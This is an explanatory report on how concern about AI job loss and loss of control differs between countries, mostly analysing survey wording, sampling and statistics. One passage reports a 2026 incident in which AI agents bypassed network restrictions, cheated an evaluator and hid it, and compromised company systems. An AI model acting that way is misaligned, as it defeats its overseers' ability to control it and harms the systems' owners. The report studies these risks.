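# Public and elite concern about AI job loss and loss of control in different countries

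## What are the two concerns, and who counts as the public and the elite?

Two worries about artificial intelligence (AI) recur in opinion polls and political speeches around the world. One is job displacement, the loss of paid work because AI systems do it instead. The other is loss of control, in which AI systems act outside human control and people cannot readily regain it. Both worries predate ChatGPT, the chatbot that the American company OpenAI released in late 2022. Alan Turing and Norbert Wiener, two founding figures of computing, had already raised the question of control. People in the United States, Britain, the European Union, Japan, South Korea, India, Nigeria and China voice both worries, to different degrees. The concerns that a country's citizens report to pollsters can differ a good deal from those that its ministers, scientists and journalists discuss.

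### Job displacement

An AI system can take over a task without taking over a job. Suppose a translation agency buys software that lets ten translators do what fifteen did before. The agency can keep all fifteen and sell more translation, or it can keep ten. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which over 100 experts helped to prepare, the outcome depends on demand. Employment can hold or rise if demand for the output grows at least as fast as productivity. Otherwise, firms may cut staff or wages. Savings in one trade can also create work in another. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), a group of 40 experts appointed by the UN General Assembly, notes in its *Preliminary Report* that over 60 per cent of jobs in 2018 were new compared with 1945. But the panel warns that without investment in skills and labour-market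 institutions, AI may displace workers and shift wealth from labour to capital.

Evidence of AI job loss was patchy up to early 2026. Bengio and colleagues cite two national studies, from Denmark and the United States, that found no discernible link between AI and total employment. Narrower studies found losses. On one online labour platform, writing jobs fell by 2 per cent and writers' monthly earnings by 5.2 per cent in the four months after ChatGPT's release, and employment of younger Americans in AI-exposed occupations has declined. "Exposed" means that AI could affect the tasks in a job, by helping the worker or replacing them, so the share of jobs that are exposed is not an estimate of how many people will lose theirs.

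In opinion research, "fear of AI job loss" can mean three things: expecting AI to reduce the number of jobs in the country, expecting it to take one's own job, or being worried about either prospect. These need not go together. A nurse might be sure that AI will reduce office employment and feel safe in her own job, but worry about her son's accountancy degree. An engineer two years from retirement might make the same forecast and not be very worried.

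*What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025) reviewed mostly American and European surveys and found that people generally think AI is more likely to raise unemployment than to lower it, but most do not expect it to replace them at work in the next few years. A pollster who asks about the national labour market will therefore tend to find more "fear" than one who asks about the respondent's own job, even among the same people. Much of the apparent disagreement between countries could come from this difference in questions alone.

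### Loss of control, alignment and existential risk

Bengio and colleagues use "loss of control" only for severe cases, in which one or more AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. They focus on the active form, in which the systems themselves undermine oversight. In the passive form, people hand over so many decisions to AI that they can no longer control the outcome.

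The authors set out three conditions for the active form. AI systems must have the necessary capabilities, such as concealing what they do and carrying out long plans. They must also tend to use those capabilities against human intentions. And people must deploy them where they have enough access and permissions to do harm. Experts disagree about all three conditions, so their estimates of the overall risk vary widely. Some consider human extinction plausible, while others think that AI systems will never acquire the capabilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time.

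Alignment, the effort to make an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend, addresses the condition about propensity. It is difficult because developers train these systems on examples and feedback rather than writing out their behaviour line by line. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. It had learned a goal that matched the intended one only while the coin stayed in the same place.

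Existential risk is a broader and more extreme notion than loss of control. It means the risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic damage to humanity's future. The phrase entered public use in May 2023, when leading AI scientists and company heads signed a one-sentence statement calling for action on "the risk of extinction from AI". Loss of control could lead to such an outcome, but it could also cause damage well short of catastrophe. Existential risk can also arise without loss of control, for example if a terrorist used AI to help make a biological weapon and the system did exactly what its user wanted. The term AI safety covers work against both dangers.

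In a 2026 case, AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks by themselves) acted against instructions outside a laboratory demonstration. OpenAI was training and testing the agents on cybersecurity work between May and July. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, the agents bypassed network restrictions, communicated between test runs that OpenAI meant to keep separate, cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. They also compromised parts of the systems of OpenAI and of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers, without a human directing the individual steps.

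The incident was not loss of control under the February 2026 definition, because people stopped it. The UN panel uses a looser definition. In its press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), it counts control as lost once people can no longer rely on being able to steer, limit or halt a system that acts by itself, so an incident that people manage to end could still be evidence of lost control. The panel argues that all three conditions came together in the incident, though it does not predict severe loss of control. Poll respondents who say that AI might "escape human control" could have either meaning in mind, or could be thinking of a film.

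The cause is also in dispute. In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) object that the panel treats a failure of corporate oversight as a puzzle about the model, which draws attention away from legal liability. The panel concedes that basic cybersecurity practices were overlooked, but considers the training methods the more serious problem. The two sides largely agree on the facts but disagree about whether to fix the company's conduct or the way it trains its systems, and the incident alone does not settle that.

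### The public and the elites

In comparisons between countries, the public means each country's adult population as sampled in surveys, and some samples represent that population better than others. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) used representative samples of about 2,000 people in each of five Western countries. Other researchers recruit volunteers from commercial online panels. In a country where many adults are offline, an online poll covers only people with internet access, who are usually younger, richer and more urban than the rest.

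Elites are people with unusual influence on the debate: political leaders, officials, scientists, company heads, union leaders and editors. The term implies neither merit nor agreement among them. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 international experts were asked which three areas of AI risk concerned them most for 2025 to 2030. Only 26.8 per cent chose weapons and cyberattacks, the most common answer, and 23.5 per cent chose concentration of power, the next most common. Since experts' priorities vary this much, a claim about what a country's elites believe needs to specify which elites.

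Trippenbach and colleagues point to political science research suggesting that elites and institutions largely determine policy on issues of low public salience, meaning issues that few people rank among the important problems. AI was such an issue in their 2025 surveys, where respondents ranked it below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. But the ranking may understate concern about AI, because someone who fears that AI will take her job may well answer "unemployment".

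### Three kinds of evidence

A national debate is what people say about AI in one country's politics, media, expert circles and public opinion. Researchers can study it through surveys, official documents and speeches, and media content.

Of these, only surveys can show how common a belief is among ordinary people, but their results are sensitive to wording, question order, sampling and timing. For example, in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, the political scientists Hoes and Gilardi (2025) asked 4,800 Americans to rate existential risks and immediate ones such as bias, misinformation and job losses. Respondents thought the existential risks were clearly less likely, but rated the potential impact of both at about the same level. A newspaper could therefore truthfully report either that the public considers the two kinds of risk equally serious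 or that it considers existential risks rather remote.

Dreksler and colleagues stress that what people think also differs from what they feel and do. For example, someone may agree that AI threatens humanity but never mention it to a candidate for office. The great majority of survey questions on AI cover only what people think.

*Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 studies, of which 28.3 per cent dealt with the United States, 8.4 per cent with China, and 5.6 per cent each with India and South Korea. Only about a tenth compared several countries. Anyone comparing eight debates is therefore mostly combining polls that different people designed for different purposes.

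Official documents and speeches show what a government or institution will publicly endorse, and in which words. They are good evidence of priorities but weak evidence of private belief, and even weaker evidence of what officials will enforce. For example, two ministers emphasized different priorities in their forewords to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Kanishka Narayan, Britain's minister for AI, wrote about trust, adoption and his country's AI Security Institute, while Ashwini Vaishnaw, India's minister for information technology, tied safety to inclusion and to fair access to data and computing power.

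The type of document also affects how expert opinion appears. Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist who led that review, also co-chairs the UN panel. In its brief on the OpenAI incident, published on 21 September 2026, the panel declined to estimate the probability of severe loss of control. Two days later, in *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*, Bengio told the council that it faced "an unprecedented threat". The two statements are compatible, but a researcher who read only the speech would form a different picture of expert opinion from one who read only the brief. The panel's *Preliminary Report* says that members need not endorse every point in it, so even a consensus text does not show what each signatory thinks.

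Small changes of wording can matter over time. In *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, Salvaggio (2026) traces official definitions of AI from 2019 to 2026 and argues that successive versions increasingly obscure the role of human designers. This is a critic's reading, and another reader might see only tidier drafting, but the method of asking who wanted an official phrase changed is sound.

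Media content shows which stories and framings reach an audience and how often, but not whether the audience took them in. Trippenbach and colleagues found that internet searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low despite heavy coverage of the 2023 statement and of government summits on AI safety. Searches for "AI regulation" rose only in August 2025, after reports linking chatbots to suicides. Where a state directs the press, newspaper content also reflects what officials permit more than what editors or readers believe. Research on media content is the smallest of the three bodies of evidence. In the review by Biały and colleagues, 3.2 per cent of the studies analysed news media.

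### Why compare the two concerns

People have long disagreed about whether concerns about AI job loss and loss of control compete for attention. In 2023 the journal *Nature* published an editorial urging people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI poses risks today. *Big bang, low bar*, a 2024 article on how to assess risks in public debate, uses that editorial as its example of critics who want to set existential risk aside. These critics argue that attention is scarce, and that talk of extinction uses it up and flatters AI companies by making their products sound powerful.

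Hoes and Gilardi tested whether news about existential risk from AI distracts people from its immediate harms, in three experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. They showed some people five news items about existential risk, others items about immediate harms or benefits, and a control group none. The existential items made people rate AI as more capable of causing catastrophe but did not consistently lower their concern about immediate harms. In one experiment, people who saw the existential items rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but this difference narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for multiple tests, and the larger follow-up did not reproduce it.

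That is decent evidence against distraction in individuals, but it is not much evidence about parliaments, research funders or newsrooms, where time and money are limited. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes this reservation explicitly. The claim that institutions are distracted depends on a chain of causes, and *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) questions each link. For instance, critics say that talk of existential risk fed investment in AI. The paper's simpler explanation is that ChatGPT prompted both the investment and the alarm.

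The concerns might instead strengthen each other. When Trippenbach and colleagues tested campaign messages on 1,063 people, the risks to jobs and to children had the greatest potential to mobilise them, and existential risk had the least. The researchers, some of whom work for groups that campaign on AI, conclude that everyday worries could build public demand for regulation that also reduces the catastrophic risks. But people worried about jobs might equally ask for better redundancy pay rather than rules on how AI systems are trained.

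Job loss is more directly connected to passive loss of control. A bank that replaces its loan officers with AI agents displaces workers and removes people who could have noticed that the agents were going wrong.

The two concerns mostly call for different remedies. For job displacement, Bengio and colleagues list unemployment insurance, training partnerships and reskilling, which belong to labour law and the welfare state. They add that studies of retraining show mixed results. For loss of control, the proposals include alignment research, tests for dangerous capabilities, restrictions on what AI systems may access, and limits on development itself. Slowing AI deployment appears among the labour measures but would also be relevant to loss of control.

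Any government can respond to job loss by amending its labour law. Loss of control is harder for most governments to address, because companies in the United States and China develop almost all the leading general-purpose models, and the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI finds that most countries lack the expertise even to assess the most capable ones. A minister in Abuja who speaks often about jobs and seldom about loss of control may therefore be focusing on the problem her ministry can act on.

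## How much does fear of AI job loss differ between countries?

In a 2026 survey, 76 per cent of adults in both South Korea and Australia expected AI to leave their country with fewer jobs over the next 20 years, compared with 26 per cent in Nigeria. This gap probably partly reflects a deep difference in national outlook, but it also depends on how many people in each country have no firm view. The order of countries also changes when pollsters ask about the respondent's own job, or about worry instead of expectation. Americans, for example, rank third of 37 countries on one question and last of four on another.

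### Forecasts for the country

The Pew Research Center, a non-partisan American polling organisation, conducted the 37-country survey. *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert et al., 2026) presented the results in September. Pew asked respondents whether AI would lead to more jobs, fewer jobs or not much difference in their own country over the next 20 years. Respondents could also say they were not sure. In the American version, Pew rotated the order of "more jobs" and "fewer jobs" so that neither answer gained from always coming first (Pew Research Center, 2026).

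Across 37 countries, the median share of people expecting AI to lead to fewer jobs was 46 per cent, according to *Most of the world expects AI to shrink the job market* (2026), an account of the findings by the technology news site TechSpot. The median was 13 per cent for those expecting little difference, 9 per cent for those expecting more jobs, and 25 per cent for those who were not sure. Each median is the figure for the middle country when all 37 are ranked, so every country counts equally, whatever its population. The four figures do not add up to 100 because the median was calculated separately for each answer.

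TechSpot's headline is a little too strong. In the median country, fewer than half of adults expect AI to shrink the job market, though they far outnumber those who expect it to grow.

The site also reports that "fewer jobs" was a more common answer than "more jobs" in 34 of the 37 countries, and names Nigeria as the only country where "more jobs" was ahead. The other two exceptions are presumably Thailand and the Philippines, where more people chose "not sure" than "fewer jobs". If so, 34 is the number of countries where "fewer jobs" was the most common answer, not the number where it was ahead of "more jobs".

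Even Nigerians were not clearly optimistic, as 27 per cent expected more jobs, 26 per cent expected fewer and nearly half gave neither answer. In a simple random sample of 1,000 people, a common size for a national poll, the margin of error on that one-point lead would be about 4.5 points, so the survey does not show which view is more common. Still, the share expecting more jobs was three times the median and more than five times the American figure of 5 per cent.

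Differences in how many people were undecided also explain part of the gap between the United States and other countries. In the American survey, 71 per cent expected fewer jobs, 10 per cent little difference and 5 per cent more jobs, while 14 per cent were not sure. Among those who gave a forecast, about 83 per cent of Americans expected fewer jobs, compared with about 68 per cent when the same calculation is applied to the 37-country medians. This reduces the American lead over the median country from 25 points to about 15, so roughly two-fifths of the apparent difference in pessimism comes from differences in how many people gave a forecast. The estimate is rough because the medians for different answers come from different countries.

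"Not sure" seems to be an opinion in itself, and a sensible one about the labour market of 2046. So it is misleading to describe a country where many people give that answer as relaxed about AI and jobs, because its people may just be less willing to predict.

Within middle-income countries, richer and better-educated people were more likely to expect fewer jobs. TechSpot reports that much of this gap came from greater uncertainty among people with less income and education. People who had heard a lot about AI were also more worried about its effect on jobs. So the share expecting job losses could rise in some countries as more people hear about AI and form a view, even if no optimists change their minds. Pew found that awareness of AI grew across its surveys, but concern grew with it only in some places.

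It is not known whether job pessimism is growing outside the United States. *How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) covered 25 countries for Pew, but before 2026 Pew had asked the jobs question only in the United States.

Pew Research Center found that the share of Americans expecting AI to lead to fewer jobs rose from 64 per cent in August 2024 to 71 per cent in June 2026. The share expecting more jobs stayed at 5 per cent, while the share expecting little difference fell from 14 to 10 per cent and the share who were unsure fell from 16 to 14 per cent. In many countries adults under 35 were the most likely to expect job losses, and in the United States their pessimism grew faster than that of older adults.

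Americans as a whole have become more pessimistic about jobs in the past two years, but not noticeably more concerned about AI in general. The share who felt more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rose from 38 per cent in December 2022 to 52 per cent in the summer of 2023. It has hardly changed since, and was 52 per cent again in June 2026.

### One's own job

The polling company Ipsos runs the AI Monitor, an annual online survey in about 30 countries. The questions include whether AI is likely to replace the respondent's current job and whether it will make the job market in their country better or worse.

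In 2026, 52 per cent of Chinese respondents expected AI to replace their job, but 55 per cent expected it to improve the job market. If both questions went to the same people, at least 7 per cent gave both answers, because the two figures add up to 107 per cent. The overlap could be much larger.

Nothing about that combination is irrational. A bookkeeper in Chengdu may expect software to do her present work within a few years and also expect to move into a better-paid job at a company that is growing because of AI. She expects replacement without expecting to be worse off. Another respondent may take "replace" to mean that the job will change beyond recognition under the same employer. A high replacement figure is evidence of expected upheaval, and it takes a second question to find out whether people dread it. (Whether Chinese respondents tell pollsters freely what they think about the economy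 is a further problem.)

S&P Global's *Consumers in Asia-Pacific and the US fear AI-related job losses* (2026) reports how many adults with internet access agreed strongly or somewhat with the statement "I am afraid that Artificial Intelligence (AI) could someday eliminate my ...". The shares were 68 per cent in India, 67 per cent in South Korea, 47 per cent in China and 45 per cent in the United States. S&P Global interviewed 2,500 Americans in March 2025 and 1,000 people in each Asian country that June. The margins of error are about two points for the American sample and three for the others. The differences between India and South Korea and between China and the United States could therefore be due to sampling error, but the gap of about 20 points between the two pairs is too large for that.

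India also had the largest share of people who agreed strongly, at 32 per cent, more than double the share in any of the other three countries. S&P Global suggests that this may be because many Indians work in software coding and call centres, where AI could automate much of the work. But only a small part of India's workforce has such jobs, so the explanation fits the urban internet users in the sample better than the country as a whole.

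The statement is awkward because it combines a prediction with an emotion. In its own summary, S&P Global leaves out the emotion and describes those who agreed as people who think AI might replace their jobs. The word "someday" also sets no time limit, which makes the prediction hard to rule out. It is also unclear who should answer. In China, 55 per cent of respondents aged 55 and over agreed, although many Chinese women have already retired by that age. Some of these respondents were presumably thinking of a job they no longer had, or of somebody else's.

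South Koreans report high concern about jobs, both in the country as a whole and their own. Among Americans, 71 per cent expected fewer jobs in the country, but only 45 per cent were afraid for their own. The two American surveys were over a year apart and sampled people differently, so the exact size of this 26-point gap is not very reliable. Its direction agrees with Dreksler and colleagues' review of mostly Western surveys. The table below compares answers to different questions within the same country.

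| Survey | When Americans answered | What they said | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| International Social Survey Programme | 2024 | Worried that AI and other machines will take over many human jobs within 10 years | 68% |
| Pew | August 2024 | AI will lead to fewer jobs in the country over 20 years | 64% |
| S&P Global | March 2025 | Afraid that AI could someday eliminate my job | 45% |
| Pew | June 2026 | AI will lead to fewer jobs in the country over 20 years | 71% |

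The American figure drops by 23 points between the first row and the third, within roughly a year. That is the same as the gap between the United States and India in the S&P Global survey. If an American answer to one of these questions is compared with an Indian answer to another, the size of the gap will depend heavily on which questions are chosen.

Ipsos' *Is Your Boss an Algorithm?* (2026), a promotional article for the company's survey panel, states that 67 per cent of workers expected AI to cause widespread job losses in their country during 2026. That is higher than Pew's median share of respondents who expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over 20 years. Differences in the samples and the list of countries may be enough to explain the gap, but "job losses" and "fewer jobs" are also different outcomes. An economy can lose a million jobs in a year and create a million others, with no fall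 in total employment. The same distinction applies to a survey by the consultancy Mercer, cited by TechSpot, in which 99 per cent of executives expected AI to lead to job cuts within two years. An executive can expect to cut jobs at her own firm without having any view on total employment.

### Worry in 29 countries

The International Social Survey Programme (ISSP) is a long-running collaboration in which research institutes ask the same questions in their own countries. In their first set of questions on digital life, the institutes asked how worried people were that machines, computer programmes and AI would take over many human jobs in the next 10 years. Bautista, Sparkman and Schapiro (2026) published a first analysis in October, *Public Comfort and Concern with Artificial Intelligence*, using answers from about 42,000 adults in 29 countries. They counted people as worried if they chose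 "very worried" or "somewhat worried" on a five-point scale.

On average, about 60 per cent of respondents were worried about AI job loss. The share was roughly 43 per cent in Finland, near the bottom, 68 per cent in the United States, and roughly 82 per cent in the Philippines, near the top. Worry was also among the highest in Greece and among the lowest in Lithuania. Bautista and colleagues warn against ranking the many countries in the middle, where the differences are small.

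Filipinos were among the most worried in the ISSP data, yet in the Pew survey they were one of only two publics that leaned towards "not sure". Different fieldwork dates could explain some of this. A simpler explanation is that people can worry about an outcome because they cannot predict it. A call-centre worker in Manila who has no idea whether her job will exist in ten years could reasonably answer "very worried" in one survey and "not sure" in the other. If this is right, the large undecided shares in Pew's poorer countries may include many worried people.

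The ISSP question covers machines and computer programmes as well as AI, so a factory worker worried about a robot arm and a translator worried about ChatGPT are counted together. That is reasonable for studying the history of automation, but it probably inflates the figure for AI, though nobody can tell by how much.

Attitudes to AI within a country vary with how it is used, so worry about jobs does not simply reflect discomfort with AI in general. The ISSP also asked how comfortable people would be riding in a driverless car or having a robot operate on them. On average, 57 per cent were uncomfortable with the car and about half with the robot surgeon. Japanese and South Korean respondents were more comfortable than most with both, yet South Koreans also had the joint highest expectation of job losses in the Pew survey. Americans were more concerned than average about jobs and driverless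 cars, but close to average on robot surgery.

### How much of the variation lies between countries

Bautista and colleagues also calculated how much of the variation in answers lies between countries rather than within them. For the three attitudes they studied, the between-country share was only about 5 to 7 per cent. Working through the calculation shows that a share this small is compatible with a range from 43 to 82 per cent across countries, so it does not mean that nationality barely matters.

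The statistic is the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), the share of total variation that lies between groups. The statistical model behind it imagines that each person has some underlying level of worry, which the survey does not observe directly. People above a threshold answer "worried" and people below it do not. A person's level is the sum of a country part, which everyone in the country shares, and an individual part. If s is the standard deviation of the country parts, that is, their typical distance from the average, then

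ICC = s² / (s² + π²/3).

The term π²/3, about 3.29, is the variance of the individual parts. This value is assumed, not measured. It is the variance of the standard logistic distribution, the bell-like curve that the model assumes individual differences follow. Fixing this value sets the scale on which the model measures the differences between countries.

For an ICC of 0.06, the middle of the reported range, rearranging the formula gives s² = 3.29 × 0.06/0.94, or about 0.21, so s is about 0.46 in log-odds. If 60 per cent of people in the average country are worried, the odds are 60 to 40, or 1.5, and the natural logarithm of 1.5 is about 0.41. A country one standard deviation below the average then has log-odds of about −0.05, or 49 per cent worried, and a country one standard deviation above has log-odds of about 0.86, or 70 per cent.

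An ICC of 6 per cent means that in a typical country, between 49 and 70 per cent of people are worried. If the country effects are normally distributed, about two-thirds of countries fall in that range. The range changes little if the ICC is instead 5 per cent (roughly 50 to 70) or 7 per cent (48 to 71).

The published figures fit a normal distribution quite well. Such a distribution would put all but one or two of the 29 countries within two standard deviations of the average, which is a range of about 38 to 79 per cent. Finland is inside that range and the Philippines is just outside it. American worry about jobs, at 68 per cent, is above average but within the typical band.

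The between-country share is nevertheless small because two people from different countries are only slightly more likely to disagree than two people from the same country. Two people picked at random from a country where 60 per cent are worried have a 48 per cent chance of disagreeing, meaning that one is worried and the other is not. If one person comes from a country where 49 per cent are worried and the other from a country where 70 per cent are, the chance rises to 50 per cent. Even for a Finn and a Filipino, it is only about 54 per cent.

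In the S&P Global survey, fear of AI job loss can differ about as much between age groups within one country as it does between the four countries. In the United States, 55 per cent of 18- to 24-year-olds were afraid that AI could eliminate their job, compared with 35 per cent of people aged 55 and over. In China, 55 per cent of the oldest group were afraid, while fewer than one in ten of the youngest adults strongly agreed that they were. Americans and Chinese were about equally afraid on average, but older Chinese were far more afraid than older Americans.

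The figure of 5 to 7 per cent could be too low or too high. The individual part of the model covers everything that makes people in one country answer differently, including noise from misread questions, passing moods and arbitrary choices between "somewhat worried" and "neither". If people answered more consistently, the variation within countries would shrink and the national share would grow. The country part includes every difference in how the national institutes ran their surveys, so a translation that made the question sound more alarming would show up as a national difference in worry. The published figures do not show which error is larger.

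National averages can still matter politically when the ICC is low. An election campaign in a country where 70 per cent of adults worry about AI and jobs is likely to differ from one in a country where 49 per cent do, because a candidate who dismisses the worry in the first country contradicts most voters. But with a low ICC, a national average should not be treated as a national character. For example, it would be misleading to say that Finns are calm about AI, since more than four in ten adults in Finland are worried.

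### Why the surveys are hard to compare

The surveys reach different people. For its spring international survey, Pew Research Center interviewed national samples by a mix of telephone, face-to-face and online methods (*Methodology*, 2026). S&P Global interviewed only adults with internet access and Ipsos recruits online, so both miss the many offline adults in poorer countries.

Pew's finding about education suggests that online polls overstate fear of job loss in countries where many people are offline. Suppose that half the adults in a middle-income country are online, and take some invented numbers that follow the pattern Pew describes. Among the online half, 60 per cent expect AI to reduce jobs and 10 per cent are unsure. Among the offline half, 30 per cent expect fewer jobs and 50 per cent are unsure. A national survey would find that 45 per cent expect fewer jobs, while an online poll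 would report 60 per cent. Weighting the online sample by age and sex would not fix this, because offline people also differ in their exposure to AI.

The error should be largest in countries such as India and small in South Korea, where nearly everyone is online. So the near tie between those two countries in the S&P Global survey may not hold for their whole populations. The survey found that education made little difference to fear of losing one's own job, but it covered only people who were already online, and the finding may not apply to those who are not.

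The surveys also offer different answer options. Pew offered "not sure", which a quarter of people in the median country chose. The ISSP offered "neither worried nor unworried", which describes a feeling rather than a lack of knowledge. S&P Global asked people to agree or disagree with a statement of fear, and some people tend to agree with any statement a pollster gives them. If that habit is more common in one country than in another, it will look like a difference in fear. A question with balanced alternatives, like Pew's, avoids most of this problem.

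Translation can shift the results in ways that are hard for outsiders to detect. A German translator could correctly render "worried" as *besorgt* or *beunruhigt*, but the second suggests somewhat more agitation. The national institutes in the ISSP use their knowledge of the local language to adapt a common questionnaire. This is probably the best available method, but no method can guarantee that "somewhat worried" expresses the same degree of worry in Tagalog and Finnish.

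The surveys also took place at different times. ISSP institutes collected their data between late 2022 and early 2026, a period that begins around the release of ChatGPT. In the United States, the share of people more concerned than excited about AI rose by 14 points in the eight months after December 2022. That is larger than the gap of about ten points between an average country and a typical high or low one in the ISSP calculation. A country that did its interviews early could therefore seem less worried than one that did them two years later, even if concern had risen equally in both. Publication dates don't reliably show when the interviews took place. S&P Global, for example, published its figures in June 2026, when they were at least a year old.

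Small differences between countries are not worth explaining, because a gap of five points within one survey could come from sampling, and a gap of 15 points between different surveys could come from wording alone. The evidence for South Korea's high level of concern is stronger, because it comes from two surveys with different questions and samples. The unusually large number of Nigerians who expect AI to create jobs is too large to be a sampling accident, although only one survey found it. How Americans compare with other countries depends on whether the question is about the country's jobs or their own, so any claim that Americans are especially afraid of AI job loss should specify which it means.

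The comparisons with China are the weakest. The ISSP data cover Taiwan but not mainland China, and Pew's recent international surveys also leave out the mainland. The Chinese figures above therefore come entirely from commercial online polls, the least reliable type of survey in a country where urban and rural working lives are very different. These polls are good enough to show that many Chinese internet users expect AI to change their work drastically and that many of them think it will improve the job market, but they provide almost no evidence about the views of older people in the countryside or of migrant workers who move between the countryside and the cities.

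## How widely do people fear that AI will escape human control?

The measured share of people who fear that AI will escape human control can be 7 per cent or 70 per cent, depending on how researchers ask. Pollsters have asked similar questions about AI and jobs in dozens of countries. They have asked about loss of control less often, and with wording so varied that the results are hard to compare. The most useful recent evidence comes from a 15-country poll, a nine-country academic survey and a very large set of interviews with users of one chatbot, but none of it supports ranking countries from most to least afraid.

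### Surveys in 15, 37 and nine countries

In June 2026 the British research firm Public First released a poll of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, including the United States, Japan, India and Nigeria. Zhang and Johnson's *AI becomes a top global concern* reports that just over a third ranked the development of AI among their top concerns for the next five years, putting it ahead of immigration, energy security and geopolitical rivalry. Loss of human control over advanced AI systems was among the most common fears, alongside job loss and misuse, and many respondents said AI that "takes control" was a major source of anxiety.

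The third who ranked AI highly did not all fear loss of control, since someone alarmed by deepfakes would count too. Zhang and Johnson give no separate percentage for loss of control and don't make clear whether respondents picked it from a list or put it in their own words. They also don't break the result down by country, so a few countries with high concern could account for much of it. *People around the world see a winner on AI* (Dahlkamp, 2026) reports that misinformation, deepfakes and job loss were the top concerns in the United States in the same poll. Loss of control ranked lower there, but it is unclear how much lower.

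Public First compared countries on whether people thought AI would make society better or worse. Americans and Canadians were the most negative on balance, and Nigerians were the most positive, followed by people in Vietnam, India and Brazil. These answers don't measure how much people in each country fear losing control of AI. Someone could be gloomy about AI because of layoffs alone, or expect great benefits and still think the technology might get out of hand.

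The same problem affects the 2026 survey by Gallup, an American polling company, which covers far more countries. *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026) presented results from the first 37 of a planned 140 countries. In 34 of them, more adults expressed positive than negative feelings about AI (Chalfant, 2026, *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*). The exceptions were the United States, Egypt and Palestine. The Netherlands, Canada, Britain, New Zealand, Ireland and Malta also ranked near the top for worry, a Gallup scientist told Gault (2026, *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway*).

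Gallup measured awareness, frequency of use, feelings, expected impact and trust. Its trust question was about whether AI provides accurate information, which has little to do with whether people can switch AI off. A Dutch respondent who told Gallup that AI made her feel worried might have been thinking of her job, her son's homework or a superintelligence escaping human control, and her answer would not show which. The Gallup scientist also suggested that people who are already under a lot of stress may feel more negative about AI as a result, and said the data could not separate general stress from feelings about AI itself.

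Gallup's definition of AI may also make people less likely to think about losing control. Lau and Nugroho's *How Gallup Developed Global Survey Questions About AI* describes test interviews with 48 people in Colombia, India, South Africa and Britain. Most of them took "AI" to mean chatbots, and an abstract definition confused them. Gallup therefore defined AI through familiar uses, such as writing text and creating images, and named specific tools. That was probably the right choice for a survey about use, but someone who has just heard AI described this way seems less likely to think of systems that evade their operators.

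Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *Beyond Killer Robots*, came closer to a direct question. In January 2026 they surveyed 1,000 people online in each of nine countries: China, Taiwan, the United States, Britain, Germany, France, Italy, Spain and Finland. Respondents rated four statements about risk on a seven-point scale:

- AI is likely to cause widespread job displacement and unemployment.
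- Increasing AI decision-making risks loss of control over people's lives.
- AI will allow political parties to manipulate voters more successfully.
- Unchecked AI development could pose existential threats to humanity.

The statement about control describes passive loss of control more closely than it describes a system escaping. A woman whose benefit claim is rejected by an algorithm has lost some control over her life, even if the algorithm did exactly what the benefits agency wanted. The existential statement is even broader, and the word "could" makes it easy to agree with. Jungherr and colleagues combined the four answers into a single measure of perceived risk, so their analysis doesn't show where people fear loss of control most.

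The survey, which was mainly about military AI, compared countries on a more concrete question about human control. Respondents rated six military uses of AI, from analysing satellite images to a defence system that detects and destroys enemy units without human intervention. The fully autonomous system had the least support in every country, but its average rating fell below the middle of the scale only in Britain, where it was 3.89 out of 7.

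People in all nine countries therefore seem to want a human involved when machines kill, though many will accept less human involvement. Differences between countries accounted for only about 5 per cent of the variation in support for military AI, close to the figure for worry about jobs in the 29-country ISSP survey. These findings are indirect evidence about fear of losing control of AI, because an army that deploys an autonomous weapon has chosen to give up some control, and respondents may assume that the army could take it back.

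### What people raise unprompted

In December 2025 Anthropic, the American developer of the chatbot Claude, invited everyone with a Claude account to be interviewed by a version of Claude about their hopes and fears about AI. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* reports that 80,508 people in 159 countries took part over one week, in 70 languages. The interviewer asked what people wanted AI to do for them, then whether AI could develop in ways that went against that vision or their values. Claude sorted the answers into categories, and one person's answer could fall into several.

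The most common concern was unreliability, at 26.7 per cent, followed by jobs and the economy, at 22.3 per cent. Existential risk came last of the 13 main categories, at 6.7 per cent. It covered AI becoming uncontrollable or misaligned as well as human extinction, so it is a fair measure of how many respondents raised the active form of loss of control.

Another 21.9 per cent of respondents raised concerns that Anthropic groups under "autonomy and agency", including AI making decisions without oversight and people becoming passive. A student in Japan complained that Claude seemed to be drawing the line between the two of them, and that even what the student said no longer felt like their own opinion. This is close to passive loss of control on a personal scale.

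Between 21.9 and 28.6 per cent of respondents raised autonomy or existential risk, depending on how many raised both. On this broad definition, fear of losing control was about as common as concern about jobs. On a narrow definition that counts only existential risk, it was less than a third as common. The broad figure overstates the fear, because the autonomy category also includes people who resent having AI forced on them, some of whom may only be annoyed by new AI features in their email.

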